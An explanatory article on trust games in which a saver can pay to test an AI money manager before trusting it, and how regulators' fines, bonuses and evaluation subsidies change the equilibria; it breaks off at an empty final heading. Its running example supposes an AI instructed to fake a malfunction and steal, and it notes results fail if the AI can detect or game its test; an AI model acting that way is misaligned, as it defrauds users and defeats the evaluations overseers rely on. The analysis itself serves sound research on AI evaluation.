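# How third-party subsidies and penalties can induce cooperation when one party can be evaluated

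## The trust problem, the evaluation and the third party

A trust game models a situation in which one party could gain by relying on another, but the other would gain more by abusing that reliance than by honoring it. A saver choosing a money manager faces this problem, as does anyone who hands a valuable parcel to an unknown courier. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, uses such models to work out when trust can benefit both sides. Two additions bring the model closer to real disputes over regulation. The party deciding whether to trust may be able to examine the other first, at a cost. An outsider, such as a regulator, may also be able to change what the two stand to gain or lose, by fining or rewarding one of them, or by paying for the examination or requiring it.

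### The game without evaluation

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver called Alice who has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. She is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI does its job, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off both the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can trust Bobble or walk out and keep her savings, but she cannot see the AI's instructions when she decides.

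In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first and Bobble's second, the game looks like this:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The standard way to predict play is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a strategy for each player such that neither can gain by switching alone. Trust met by cooperation is not an equilibrium, because Bobble can raise its payoff from 25 to 150 by defecting. This gain of 125 is the temptation. Trust met by defection is not an equilibrium either, because Alice loses 100 and could get 0 by not trusting.

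Alice's remaining option is to walk out. If Bobble cooperates with probability p, trusting it earns her 25p − 100(1 − p) = 125p − 100 on average, so she leaves whenever she thinks p is below 80%. Once she leaves, Bobble earns nothing whatever its AI would have done, so it has no reason to become more honest. In every equilibrium of this game, both players get 0 and a deal worth 50 never happens.

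Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe a trap much like this one. An internet provider chooses between high and low quality, which the customer cannot write into the contract. Low quality is cheaper for the provider whether or not the customer signs, so the customer expects it and doesn't sign. They point out that making high quality more valuable to the customer doesn't help unless the provider also has a reason to supply it. Likewise, if Alice's share of an honest deal rose from 25 to 40, Bobble would still rather take the 150. Any remedy has to change Bobble's incentives, either directly or through something Alice does.

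One such remedy is commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a course of action. If Bobble could publicly and irrevocably commit to cooperating before Alice decided, she would trust it and both would earn 25. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower sees the commitment and responds. A promise alone would not persuade Alice, because she knows that once she has handed over the money, keeping the promise would cost Bobble 125.

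### Adding an evaluation that costs 7

Suppose now that Bobble shares part of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and find out what it will do. Kovařík and colleagues call this simulation. They assume that it is always right, and that the AI either cannot tell it is being tested or cannot act on that knowledge. Bobble must also deliver the same AI that it submitted for the test. These assumptions are generous, and the results differ if the evaluation can err or the evaluated party can game it.

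After Alice evaluates the AI, her only sensible strategy is to trust it if it is cooperative and walk out if it would steal. Evaluation therefore adds a single row to the table.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice evaluates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

No cell in the first two rows is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one player would gain by switching actions. Any equilibrium with trade must therefore be mixed, with each player randomising at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, finds such equilibria by what he calls the payoff-equating method. A player who mixes two actions must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise they would drop the worse one.

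Start with Alice, and let q be the probability that Bobble defects.

- Blind trust brings her 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q.
- Evaluation brings her 18(1 − q) − 7q = 18 − 25q.
- The two are equal when 100q = 7, so q = 7/100.

An evaluation costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever it catches Bobble defecting, so it breaks even when that happens 7% of the time. Alice would always evaluate if Bobble defected more often than that, and never if it defected less often.

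Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly rather than evaluating. A cooperative AI earns Bobble 25 either way, since it passes the evaluation. A thieving AI earns Bobble 150 if Alice trusts blindly and 0 if she evaluates, for an average of 150t. These payoffs are equal when t = 25/150 = 1/6, so Alice trusts blindly one time in six and evaluates the other five.

At these rates, Alice expects 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble expects 25. Alice would get 0 if she walked out, so she stays and the equilibrium holds.

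Both players do better than they did without evaluation, but together they average 41.25 per encounter, 8.75 less than the 50 they would earn from reliable cooperation. Two thirds of that shortfall is programmers' fees, which average 5.83 per encounter. The rest is profit lost when Alice evaluates, finds a thieving AI and leaves, which happens in a little under 6% of encounters. In a further 1.2%, she trusts the AI without evaluating it and loses her savings. Alice bears the whole shortfall, since Bobble averages 25, exactly what it would earn by always being honest.

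Each player's rate depends on the other player's payoffs. Alice's rate of 5/6 depends only on Bobble's payoffs of 25 and 150, not on the cost of evaluation. Kovařík and colleagues show that for any evaluation cost c between 0 and 20, Alice evaluates five times in six and Bobble defects with probability c/100. Lowering the cost therefore makes Bobble defect less often but doesn't change how often Alice evaluates. Alice's payoff is 25 − 1.25c, which reaches 0 at c = 20, and above that cost the equilibrium with trade disappears.

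Rasmusen points out that the actions of the saver and the company only need to look random from outside, which is his answer to the objection that neither would really choose at random. For example, 7% of a large population of companies like Bobble might ship a thieving AI while the rest never do, and five in six of the savers they face might be careful. He finds another objection more troubling. A player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason to stick to the exact rate the equilibrium requires, yet even a small departure from it makes the other player change its behavior. The figures of 5/6 and 7% are better read as the rates at which the incentives balance than as a forecast of what a particular saver like Alice will do.

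The improvement for both sides does not depend on these particular numbers. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the evaluated party could commit to an action. They prove that in every such game, except certain games with ties in the payoffs, evaluation at a low enough cost creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the old ones.

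Outside that class, evaluation can do harm. In one example, two founders build a business together and one of them locks the profits behind a password. Without evaluation the partnership works, because the other founder has almost no chance of guessing the password and would go to jail for a wrong guess. If she could cheaply simulate her partner's choice of password, she would steal the money, so her partner would refuse to start the business. A third party that makes evaluation cheaper should first check that a lack of trust is what prevents cooperation.

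### The equilibrium in which Alice still walks out

Evaluation makes cooperation possible without making it certain. The old outcome, in which Alice leaves and nobody earns anything, is still an equilibrium.

To see why, suppose Alice expects Bobble to cooperate with some low probability p. Her expected payoff from evaluating is 25p − 7, because she always pays the fee of 7 but earns 25 only if Bobble cooperates. This is negative for any p below 28%. Trusting Bobble without evaluating is even worse, so she walks away without hiring a programmer. Bobble then gets 0 from her whatever it does, so it loses nothing by rarely cooperating, which in turn justifies her decision to walk away.

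The option to evaluate narrows the range of beliefs that prevent cooperation. Before, Alice walked out whenever she put the chance that Bobble would be honest below 80%; now she does so only below 28%, or in general below c/25. But some such range remains for any positive fee. Nash equilibrium gives no grounds for choosing between the two outcomes, and Turocy and von Stengel treat both equilibria of a similar game as legitimate recommendations, even though one is better for everybody. A market in which savers have learned to expect theft may stay empty even though a test for theft is available at a reasonable price.

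### Why Alice does not simply evaluate every time

Alice and Bobble can't sustain a plan in which Alice always evaluates and Bobble always cooperates, because Alice must pay a fee of 7 for the evaluation. Under this plan, Alice would get 18, which is more than her 16.25, and Bobble would still get 25. But if Bobble always cooperates, the programmer always gives Alice the same answer, so she does better to skip the evaluation and keep the full 25. Once Bobble expects her to skip it, Bobble can get 150 by defecting and no longer uses the honest AI.

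A low fee does not solve this problem. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with an evaluation that costs only 2, in a game where honest dealing pays each side 20 and a betrayal moves 100 from one to the other. Alice and her partner could get 18 and 20 if she pays for the evaluation and her partner is honest. But she can save the 2 by trusting blindly, which again gives her partner a reason to betray her.

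Alice lacks a binding commitment to evaluate. If she were bound to evaluate every time, and Bobble knew it, Bobble would cooperate, because honesty would earn 25 and theft 0. Any binding rate above 5/6 would also make honesty the better choice for Bobble, and at a rate just above that, Alice would pay about 5.8 in fees on average and keep about 19.2. One way to bind herself is to pay the programmer in advance and show Bobble the receipt. Announcing that she will evaluate does not help, for the same reason that Bobble's promise to behave did not.

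The two commitments differ greatly in size, however. Bobble must resist a temptation of 125 to keep its word, while Alice must resist saving 7 to keep hers. *The Argument*, a 2026 page from Kovařík's research team, gives a starker contrast for a different trust game. Without evaluation, cooperation in that game requires a credible threat of punishment backed by $100,000 worth of commitment, while with evaluation it requires a commitment worth $100, enough to ensure that the test is run. On this view, an evaluation matters less for its result than for how much it reduces the demands on every other means of securing cooperation.

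### Where a third party can push

If the missing piece is a modest commitment on Alice's side, an outsider might be able to supply it. Vojtěch Kovařík, the first author of the 2023 paper, raised this possibility in December 2025. A third party can change the payoffs of the game through subsidies and penalties. Without evaluation, he observed, it has to work mainly on the party that might betray, by punishing betrayal or by paying extra for good conduct. Evaluation opens a second route. The third party can cover Alice's evaluation costs, or it can require her to evaluate and fine her if she does not. And moving Alice to evaluate, he suggested, might be less expensive than moving the other side to resist temptation. (He had in mind a courier who might steal a parcel, but the structure is the same.)

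He offered this informally, without proving a theorem. It was one of several illustrations, alongside reputation and repeated dealings, of how evaluation might reduce the reliance on other tools. He made no claim about how generally the pattern holds, and he left it to readers to formalize the illustrations.

The running example shows why the suggestion is attractive. A regulator who works on Bobble has to outweigh a temptation of 125, while one who works on Alice has to outweigh a fee of only 7. But working on Alice isn't necessarily cheaper. A fine that deters everybody is never collected and costs the regulator little beyond the means to enforce it, whereas the regulator has to pay a subsidy for evaluations each time Alice evaluates. The third party's outlay, the amount it actually pays in equilibrium, can therefore be very different from what it threatens or promises. Each player's rate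 also depends on the other's payoffs, so changing what Bobble stands to lose may change Alice's behaviour instead. This effect is familiar from inspection games, in which an inspector checks on somebody who may be breaking a rule.

Alice does three jobs in the example: she decides whether there will be an evaluation and what will follow from it (the planner), she carries it out or pays for it (the evaluator), and she entrusts her savings to the AI (the customer). Outside the example, different actors may do these jobs. A government might set the rules, an independent testing service might run the tests, and ordinary citizens might use the product. Bobble's side also has separate roles. The programmer examines the AI, but the company that instructed the AI makes the strategic choice, and any fine or reward has to reach whoever makes that choice.

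The calculations above depend on Alice being both the evaluator and the customer. She is willing to pay 7 because the 100 at risk is her own. A testing service that approves a thieving AI without doing the evaluation saves 7 at the risk of someone else's 100.

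## Fines and bonuses aimed at the party being evaluated

A regulator can change Bobble's payoffs and leave Alice's as they are. Suppose nobody can test Bobble, the AI, in advance, so Alice must either trust it blindly or decline to deal with it, but the regulator always learns afterwards whether Bobble stole her money. The regulator can then fine Bobble for theft, pay it a bonus for honesty, or do both.

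### What a fine or a bonus has to outweigh

Bobble earns 150 from theft and 25 from honesty, so the temptation is 125. A fine of F reduces the proceeds of theft to 150 − F, so honesty earns more only if F is above 125. A bonus of B raises the return on honesty to 25 + B, so B must also be above 125. If the regulator uses both, F + B must be above 125.

Smaller amounts don't change the outcome. With a fine of 100, Bobble would still get 50 from theft, twice what it gets from honesty, so Alice would still walk out.

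| | Bobble's payoff if honest | Bobble's payoff if it steals | Regulator's outlay per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 126 | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| Bonus of 126 | 151 | 150 | 126 |
| Fine of 100 and bonus of 26 | 51 | 50 | 26 |

All three schemes make honesty worth 1 more to Bobble than dishonesty, but they cost the regulator very different amounts. The regulator's outlay counts only payments due on the equilibrium path, which consists of the moves players make in equilibrium. A bonus rewards the conduct the regulator wants, so the regulator pays it every time the scheme works. Here it would pay 126 to bring about a deal worth 50. A fine applies to conduct that no longer happens, so the regulator never collects it.

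For the threat to work, though, the regulator must be able to get at the money. A thieving Bobble holds 150, enough to pay a fine of 126, unless it has already spent or hidden the proceeds. If the regulator could only ever recover Alice's 100, it would need a bonus of more than 25 to make up the difference. (The threshold also rises if some thefts go undetected or if honest companies sometimes get fined by mistake.)

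The fine also leaves the old equilibrium in which Alice walks out. That equilibrium is now fragile, because Bobble never does worse by being honest than by stealing, and does better whenever Alice trusts it. The regulator can remove the equilibrium by giving the fine to Alice. With a fine of 126, Alice would end up with 26 even if Bobble robbed her, so she would do better to trust Bobble whatever she expected it to do.

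### Promises that nobody has to keep

Some outsiders cannot fine anyone. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an interested party that cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any action or take money from the players. It can only promise payments that depend on what all the players do. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the interested party can observe the players' actions and that the players believe it will pay.

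The outsider assumes only that the players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the other players do, and strictly better in at least one case. The outsider's promises implement a set of outcomes if, once they are added to the payoffs, at least one outcome survives the removal of dominated strategies and every surviving outcome belongs to the set. They are a k-implementation if the outsider also pays no more than k in total at any surviving outcome, even if it promises more at other outcomes.

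In one example, two users choose between a fast service and a slow one. A user alone on the fast service gets a payoff of 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both pick the same service, each gets half as much.

| | User 2 picks fast | User 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 picks fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| User 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the two users to choose different services. It promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both pick fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both pick slow.

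| | User 2 picks fast | User 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 picks fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| User 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now better for user 1 whatever user 2 does (13 versus 4, or 6 versus 2), and slow is better for user 2 (4 versus 3, or 12 versus 6). So user 1 picks fast, user 2 picks slow, and the outsider owes nothing.

The same method works for any pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. To make a player's part in some outcome dominant, the outsider has to make it attractive against everything the others might do. Where the others depart from the plan, it can promise as much as it likes, because those cases won't arise. Where the others follow the plan, it has to match whatever the player could gain by deviating alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible outlay for a single outcome z is therefore

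k(z) = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating alone from z.

For a Nash equilibrium, this sum is zero by definition. The converse also holds: an outcome that isn't an equilibrium always costs something.

Applied to Alice and Bobble, the formula gives these prices:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 125 | 100 |
| Alice walks out | 25 | 0 |

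The outcome everybody would like, in which Alice trusts Bobble and Bobble is honest, is the most expensive of the four for the outsider to bring about. Alice has no reason to deviate from it, but Bobble could gain 125 by stealing, so the outsider has to pay Bobble that much for being honest. The outsider would also promise to cover Alice's losses if Bobble robbed her, which would cost nothing because Bobble would be honest. Covering her losses without paying Bobble would be a mistake, because Alice would trust, Bobble would steal, and the outsider would pay 100 each time.

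A regulator that can fine Bobble avoids this cost, because it can make theft worse for Bobble instead of making honesty better. It can then induce cooperation without paying anything, even though cooperation was not an equilibrium of the original game.

Evaluation can help an outsider without that power, because it creates a mixed equilibrium with trade. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that mixed equilibria also have a price of zero, provided that the outsider can see the probabilities the players use and not just the resulting actions. They have in mind a system administrator who can read the programs users submit. Such an outsider could in principle move Alice and Bobble from the equilibrium in which Alice walks out to the one in which they trade, although Bobble would still defect 7% of the time.

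### A tax that goes back to the players

In *Data sharing games* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2021), the regulator can tax but has no money of its own to spend. A citizen decides whether to supply accurate data, and a large data owner, such as Google or a government, decides whether to pay for the data and protect it. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

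The regulator takes a fraction x of any defector's payoff and divides the proceeds equally between the two players. A lone defector keeps 6 − 6x + 3x = 6 − 3x, and the player it exploited receives 3x. If both players defect, each still gets 1, because each gets back the amount it was taxed.

- Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 5 > 6 − 3x, so x must exceed 1/3.
- Against a defector, cooperating is better when 3x > 1, so again x must exceed 1/3.

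At any rate above a third, both players cooperate, and the regulator neither collects nor pays anything.

The two thresholds are equal only because of these particular payoffs. If T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the exploited player's payoff, the thresholds are 2(T − R)/T and 2(P − S)/T. If T were 8 instead of 6, they would be 3/4 and 1/4. At a rate of 50%, a player would then want to cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator, so in each pure equilibrium one player would exploit the other.

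Returning the money has two opposite effects. It weakens deterrence because half the tax goes back to the defector. Without the refund, a rate above 1/6 would be enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But the refund also compensates the victim. Without it, a player who expected the other to defect would get 0 by cooperating and 1 − x by defecting, so mutual defection would remain an equilibrium at any rate below 100%.

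Splitting the fine equally would fail for Alice and Bobble. If the regulator taxed theft at rate x and gave half the proceeds back to Bobble, Bobble would keep 150 − 75x. Even at a rate of 100%, that is 75, more than the 25 it would get by cooperating. If all the proceeds went to Alice, a rate above 5/6 would be enough. The data owner would get 5 by cooperating and gains only 1 more by defecting, while Bobble gains 125 on top of its 25, so Bobble can't be allowed to share in its own fine.

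Gallego and colleagues also simulated repeated play among simple learning programs, with a regulator that was also a learning program and tried to raise the players' average payoff. Without a regulator, the players came to defect. A regulator that could set any tax rate up to 50% raised the average payoff to about 3 out of a possible 5. A regulator limited to rates of 0, 15, 30 and 50% only slowed the players' shift to defection. A 50% tax is enough in the one-shot analysis, so the problem seems to be how the regulator and the players learned, not the tax itself.

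Bonuses helped the players learn to cooperate. The regulator paid each player extra for mutual cooperation during the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. When the bonus was 1, equal to the temptation in this game, cooperation continued after the payments stopped. In runs without the tax, even high bonuses failed to sustain cooperation. The evidence is limited to a few runs with very simple learners, but it suggests that a regulator might use a temporary bonus to establish cooperation and a standing penalty to maintain it at little cost.

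### What incentives cost while a population adjusts

The calculations so far assume that everyone responds to a fine at once. In evolutionary models, people instead try out strategies and copy those who are doing better, so some misbehave for a while and the institution has to deal with them.

In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) calculate what it costs an institution to reward or punish players in a population of N. The institution either raises every cooperator's payoff by θ or lowers every defector's payoff by θ. In the simplest version, this costs it θ for each person rewarded or punished. Punishment therefore costs the institution money, as prosecuting someone would, whereas the fines above brought money in.

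How large must θ be? For cooperation to prevail a fraction ω of the time, they find that it must be at least

θ₀ = log(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β) − Δ,

where Δ is the average payoff advantage of cooperators over defectors, and β measures how reliably people copy whoever is doing better. In a prisoner's dilemma Δ is negative, so −Δ is the average gain from defecting. When copying is very reliable, the first term vanishes and the incentive only has to match that gain, much as a fine on Bobble has to match its temptation. When copying is erratic, a target above one half requires more.

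The total cost depends on whether the incentive is large enough to make cooperation pay. For the prisoner's dilemma, in the limit of very reliable copying, the expected costs are:

| | θ too small | θ large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reward cooperators | N²θ/(N − 1) | N²θ |
| Punish defectors | N²θ | N²θ/(N − 1) |

With 100 players and a sufficient incentive, rewards cost 10,000θ and punishments about 101θ. When cooperation prevails, a single defector occasionally appears among 99 cooperators and survives for about 101 steps before switching back. Rewards cost more because the institution pays for 99 of them at each step, compared with one punishment. These figures understate the cost of rewards, because the count stops once everybody behaves alike and so leaves out the rewards that a fully cooperative population would go on collecting.

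If the incentive is too small, the ranking reverses and punishment costs more than reward, because the institution then faces 99 defectors and one cooperator. A regulator that sets its penalty too low therefore pays to punish nearly everybody without changing their behavior. The smallest sufficient incentive is not always the cheapest. Duong and colleagues find that the total cost can fall over some range as θ grows, because more people switch to cooperation, so the institution has to find the best level numerically. In every game they study, rewards and punishments cost the same when people copy each other almost at random, and neither has much effect on behavior.

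These results come from games in which everyone plays the same role and the institution knows exactly how many people are cooperating. They support the preference for penalties when the aim is to limit the institution's spending, but rewards can do better when the measure is how much coordination they produce. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models two firms that can agree in advance to adopt different technologies instead of competing with the same one. An institution has a fixed budget per head to reward firms that keep the agreement or punish those that break it. When the whole budget went to compliance, rewards produced more coordination than punishments at every budget level tested.

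When part of the budget went to rewarding firms for joining the agreement, punishment did better than rewards over much of the range in the version where the advanced technology was very profitable, though by at most about 7.5 percentage points. In the less profitable version, rewards did better by up to 31 points. Ogbo and colleagues measure how much coordination an incentive of a given size produces, and they don't count the money punishment leaves unspent when everybody complies as a benefit. They also let firms stay out of the agreement, and they cite earlier research in which sanctions discouraged people from joining. A fine that Bobble can avoid by being honest shouldn't keep it out of the market, since honesty still earns it 25, but a company that feared the regulator's mistakes might stay out.

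### Contracts between the players

Alice and Bobble might be able to do without a regulator's money by using a compensation mechanism proposed by the economist Hal Varian, in which the players first offer to pay each other for cooperating. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, examines the version that Andreoni and Varian applied to the prisoner's dilemma in 1999 and shows that it can leave a player worse off than plain cooperation would. In his example, mutual cooperation is worth 7 to one player and 5 to the other. The first has to offer more than 4 to outweigh the second's temptation to defect. If the second offers 3 in return, both end up with about 6, which is about 1 less than the first would get from plain cooperation.

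The method doesn't help Alice. She would have to offer Bobble 125 for an honest deal that brings her 25. She would end up down 100 and Bobble would have 150, the same result as if Bobble had robbed her.

Bobble can do far better by pledging its own money. Fligler proposes a "losing contract", in which each player agrees to forfeit part of its payoff if it defects, and nobody else receives it. The forfeit must exceed the most the player could gain by defecting, whatever the others do. Bobble would have to pledge more than 125, which it never pays. It should be glad to sign, because it earns 25 with the contract and nothing without it. More generally, Fligler shows that in his version of the prisoner's dilemma, signing is a dominant strategy for every player if the contract takes effect only when all have signed.

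This is the same as the regulator's fine, except that Bobble has requested it. It still needs an outsider with the power to take the money and make sure that no player gets it back. With only two players, paying the forfeit to Alice as compensation, instead of destroying it, works well. With three or more, the recipients can return some of it to the defector. In one of Fligler's games, a defector who owes another player 10 ends up with 6, compared with 7 for cooperating. If the recipient returns 2 of the 10, the defector ends up with 8, and both are better off than if the defector had cooperated.

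Letting players make binding offers can also lower their total payoff. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this result, which Jackson and Wilkie published in 2005, with a game in which two drivers head towards each other. The total payoff is highest when driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively. But driver 1 can promise to pay driver 2 a sum of 20 if exactly that happens. Going straight is then better for driver 1 whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 has to swerve, and the payoffs are 2 and 0. Driver 1 gains 1 from a promise it never has to keep, while the total falls from 3 to 2.

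Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to limit each round of promises to a small amount and to continue only if everybody agrees. If anyone tries to exploit the process, the others can stop it and fall back on the original equilibrium, which one small promise can't destroy. In one example, a joint project would give player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a loss of 3, so player 2 refuses. Player 1 then promises to pay player 2 one more unit in each of six rounds, and the project goes ahead with payoffs of 4 and 3. Geffner and colleagues prove that, with rare exceptions, this procedure can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the players will find such a division.

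Language models have had some success with contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, in four social dilemmas, including a trust game. The agents proposed contracts, voted on them and then decided whether to accept the winning contract. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates.

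| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including partners' dealings with others in turn | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with partners' own past dealings only | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, though the simpler form of reputation does so only under a weaker notion of equilibrium. When Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful agents spread through the population, contracts, mediation and repeated play all came close to 1, while the population without a mechanism fell to 0.02.

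The agents had the most difficulty writing a good contract in the trust game. Most agents' proposals would have made cooperation an equilibrium only 50 to 67% of the time, although the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 83%. In the public goods game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot, 94% of the proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant. The experiment enforced every contract automatically and at no cost, so the agents, unlike Alice, didn't have to worry about whether anyone could make Bobble pay.

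## Paying for the evaluation

A regulator can also help Alice pay the programmer's fee without changing Bobble's payoffs. Under a cost subsidy, the regulator pays her a sum s for each evaluation, whatever the programmer finds. Suppose Alice can again have the AI tested for 7 before she decides. With the subsidy, the test costs her only 7 − s.

### Paying part of the fee

For Alice, a subsidy of s is the same as a fee lowered by s. In the equilibrium with trade, Bobble's probability of defecting, q, is (7 − s)/100. Alice still evaluates five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs.

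A subsidy of 3.5, half the fee, therefore halves Bobble's defection rate and leaves the number of evaluations unchanged. Kovařík and colleagues don't work through a partial subsidy, but the figures in this table follow from their payoffs.

| Subsidy | Alice evaluates | Bobble defects | Regulator's outlay | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff | Joint payoff minus outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
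| 0 | 5/6 | 7% | 0 | 16.25 | 25 | 41.25 |
| 3.5 | 5/6 | 3.5% | 2.92 | 20.63 | 25 | 42.71 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 1% | 5.00 | 23.75 | 25 | 43.75 |
| 7.01 | always | 0% | 7.01 | 25.01 | 25 | 43.00 |

With the subsidy of 3.5, Alice gains 4.38. Two thirds of that comes from the regulator and the rest from Bobble's better behavior. Bobble gains nothing. Alice orders as many evaluations as she did before, so a regulator that judged the scheme by counting them would think it had failed.

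The equilibrium in which Alice walks out still exists under a partial subsidy. Without a subsidy, she leaves if she thinks the chance that Bobble will cooperate is below 28%. A subsidy of 3.5 lowers this threshold to 14%, and a subsidy of 6 lowers it to 4%. If she leaves rather than pay for the test, the subsidy goes unused, so it costs the regulator nothing but has no effect.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) find that small observation costs do even more damage in many standard games, including those where a leading firm moves first and a rival responds. If the rival has to pay even a little to observe the leader's choice, both firms earn what they would if the rival couldn't observe it at all. The rival sees no point in paying to confirm what it already believes, so the leader has no reason to stick to the choice the rival expects. But Morgan and Vardy also find that moving first becomes valuable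 again when the players are not fully rational. A small fee may therefore do less harm among real people than the theory implies.

Some subsidies are too small to matter in any equilibrium. Suppose the programmer charged 30. Trade requires that Alice pay at most 20, so a subsidy of 8 would change nothing because she would still pay 22. With a subsidy of 12 she would pay 18, and there would be an equilibrium with trade. In it, Bobble would defect 18% of the time, and the two would earn 27.5 in total for a subsidy outlay of 10.

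### Paying slightly more than the whole fee

A subsidy of exactly 7 doesn't rule out the bad outcome. If Alice is certain that Bobble will steal, a free evaluation and walking out both bring her 0, so she may still walk out. A subsidy slightly above 7 breaks the tie. At 7.01, evaluating earns her 25.01 if Bobble is honest, compared with 25 from blind trust. If Bobble is a thief, it earns her 0.01, compared with 0 from walking out. Whatever she expects Bobble to do, she does better by evaluating. Bobble knows this and can get 25 by being honest and 0 by stealing, so cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome.

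Kovařík and colleagues generalize this result, proving that in any game the evaluator always evaluates once a subsidy exceeds the cost of evaluating. The evaluated party is then in the position of a Stackelberg leader, since the other player will see its choice and respond. The regulator's subsidy to Alice therefore gives Bobble the ability to commit, which it lacked at the start.

This last step is expensive. With a subsidy of 6.99, the regulator pays for five evaluations in six, and its outlay is 5.83 per encounter. With 7.01, it pays for every one, and the outlay jumps to 7.01. Theft was already down to one encounter in 10,000, so the extra evaluations add almost nothing to the conduct of a company that is already trading. What the regulator gets for its money is the removal of the equilibrium without trade. It might therefore pay the full fee until savers and companies are used to dealing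 with each other, and then cut back to a partial subsidy, under which trade is still an equilibrium. (All of this assumes that the regulator can tell a real evaluation from an invoice for one.)

### What the information is worth

Kovařík and colleagues measure what an evaluation is worth by its value of information, which is how much better the evaluator would do on average if she could see the other player's action before choosing her own. They hold the other player's behavior fixed in this calculation.

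For Alice, the value depends on what she would do without the information:

- If Bobble defects less than 20% of the time, she would trust it. Knowing its action saves her 100 whenever it defects, so the information is worth 100q.
- If Bobble defects more than 20% of the time, she would walk out. Knowing its action lets her earn 25 whenever it is honest, so the information is worth 25(1 − q).

The information is worth little when Bobble is almost always honest or almost always dishonest, and its value peaks at 20 in between. An evaluator who only sometimes evaluates must be indifferent, so the information must be worth exactly what she pays for it. At a fee of 7, this happens at defection rates of 7% and 72%. The equilibrium with trade is at 7%. Kovařík and colleagues also show that an equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when the information is worth no more than the fee, so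 72% is the lowest defection rate at which Alice walks out in equilibrium. An evaluation that costs more than 20 can't support trade, because the information is never worth that much.

A subsidy of 3.5 moves the two rates to 3.5% and 86%. In the equilibrium with trade, the subsidy makes information cheaper but also less valuable, because Bobble now defects so rarely that there is little to find out.

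The same pattern holds in every two-player game of this kind. As the cost changes, the equilibria can change abruptly at a finite number of breakpoints. Between breakpoints, the evaluator can keep her strategy constant while the evaluated party's strategy changes linearly with the cost. In Alice's game the breakpoints are at 0 and 20. Kovařík and colleagues construct a coordination game in which the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of actions. So a regulator that has seen a small subsidy work smoothly can't assume that a larger one will too.

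### When a cheaper evaluation helps both sides

Kovařík and colleagues proved that in generalised trust games, a cheap enough evaluation can make both players better off when a lack of trust is the only obstacle. A subsidy can therefore help when the market price of evaluation is too high.

Their proof also shows where Alice's rate of 5/6 comes from. The evaluated party mixes between the action it would like to commit to and some deviation from it. For each possible deviation, the proof uses the ratio of what the party gains if the evaluator doesn't look to what it loses if she does. Bobble gains 125 from theft if Alice trusts blindly and loses 25 if she evaluates, a ratio of 5 to 1, so she has to evaluate 5 times out of 6. In general, if the ratio is r, the evaluator evaluates with probability r/(1 + r).

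If Bobble has several possible deviations, the one with the highest ratio determines the evaluation rate. Suppose Bobble could also instruct the AI to skim a smaller sum, for a total of 60, and that Alice would walk out if she discovered it. The ratio would be only 35 to 25. Skimming would earn Bobble 60 × 1/6 = 10 on average, less than the 25 it gets from honesty, so the evaluations that limit large thefts also rule out small ones. As the cost of evaluation to Alice falls towards zero, so does the probability of the deviation, and both players' payoffs approach what they would get if Bobble could commit to honesty.

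### When a subsidy does harm

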